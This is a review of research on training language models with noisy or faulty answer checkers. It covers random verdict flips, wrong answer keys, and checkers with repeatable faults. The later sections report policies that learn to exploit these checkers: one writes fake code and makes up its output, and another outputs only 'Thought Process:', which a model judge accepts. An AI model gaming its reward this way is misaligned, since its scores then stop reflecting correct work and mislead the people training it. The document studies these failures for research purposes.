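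Lv and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, the policy's best score on MATH-500, a standard test, was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with none reversed and about 5% before training. At 50%, training collapsed. The 150 training steps they plotted used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions, so few if any questions came up twice, and the errors were in practice fresh.

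The flips removed only 3.8 points of a 71-point gain, but that was about two thirds of the part that depended on checking the answers. The team also tried a reward that ignored the answer and only counted phrases such as "First I need to", and the policy's best score was 70.2%. Most of the gain evidently came from changing how the model set out its reasoning, which doesn't require correct verdicts, and only 5.6 points depended on checking the answers. These estimates are rough because they compare the best scores from separate runs. The phrase reward also had a repeatable fault. Later in training, the policy kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

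Fresh errors average out here for much the same reason as random label flips. Many of these systems judge each response against others to the same question, using

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the response more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

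(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

which is the factor that appears when preference labels flip at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the analysis to checkers that wrongly accept and wrongly reject at different rates. What matters is J, the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. In their theory, the policy improves whenever J is above zero, and noise affects how quickly it learns but not how good it eventually becomes.

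Training runs must eventually stop, though, and a slower run may end with a worse policy. The theory also implies that the delay is greatest near the end. Ten times as much training eventually cuts the share of wrong answers by a factor of 100 with a perfect checker, but only by a factor of 10 with one that sometimes rejects right answers. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, lists the results of Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. The policy scored 20.8 with a clean checker. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

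Plesner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short programs. When they reversed the test results for whole groups of responses, the average score fell by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%. They used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly 3 points.

Errors on single responses did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The way the advantage is calculated may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are right and the checker reverses all eight verdicts, the rewards are still equal, so the advantages don't change. If it reverses only one, that response gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get 0.4, so training strongly discourages a right answer. Lv and colleagues had assumed that errors on single responses would have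 minimal effect on the final policy.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real checkers rarely make independent random errors. If the answer key is wrong, the checker makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the answers were right in a dataset that earlier researchers had used as an example of entirely wrong answer keys.

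With those removed, a Qwen mathematics model trained on wrong answers alone scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded for putting any answer in the required format. The harm was modest at lower noise rates. With 10% of the answers wrong, the average loss across the benchmarks was 1.5 points.

Their most relevant test for label cleaning used real human mistakes. The researchers hand-checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and corrected 372. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave policies that were 5% to 12% less accurate than training on the corrected ones. This is unusually direct evidence that correcting human errors improves a policy. But 62% of the checked examples were wrong, far more than most estimates for preference data, and the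 training did not use a reward model.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two groups of studies mostly tested different errors. Lv and colleagues used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answers, many of which the model already tended to give. Gupta and Joshi also found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise is hard to generalize to other models. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate.

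Some Qwen models may also have seen the test questions before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why, but a benchmark on which random rewards work so well is a poor test of how much noise training can tolerate.

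### Errors that a policy can repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with repeatable ones. It trained two small models on sums with decimals and added different faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

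The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Responses that opened with "Certainly" then did the sum normally. To include "python", the model wrote what looked like code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common such behaviour was before training and whether it usually accompanied right or wrong answers. Rare behaviour that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out before the policy could exploit it.

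The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well the trained policy would perform. One faulty checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and the policy's accuracy stalled. A stricter version accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right one. This version made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

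Repeatable rejections usually did less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Policies can learn to exploit faults in language model judges without any help from experimenters. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

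A reward model trained on preference pairs is more like these judges than like a checker that errs at random. Each annotator mistake is a new error, but training makes whatever doesn't average out a fixed part of the reward model's scores, so the policy is trained on the same error repeatedly. A policy that still learns well when 40% of a checker's verdicts are reversed may therefore not do so with a reward model trained on 40% flipped labels.

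Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the harm where accuracy had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For preference training, the nearest equivalent would be to have careful annotators judge the policy's latest responses during training. That would also give the reward model labels on the responses it is about to score, which cleaning the original dataset can't do.
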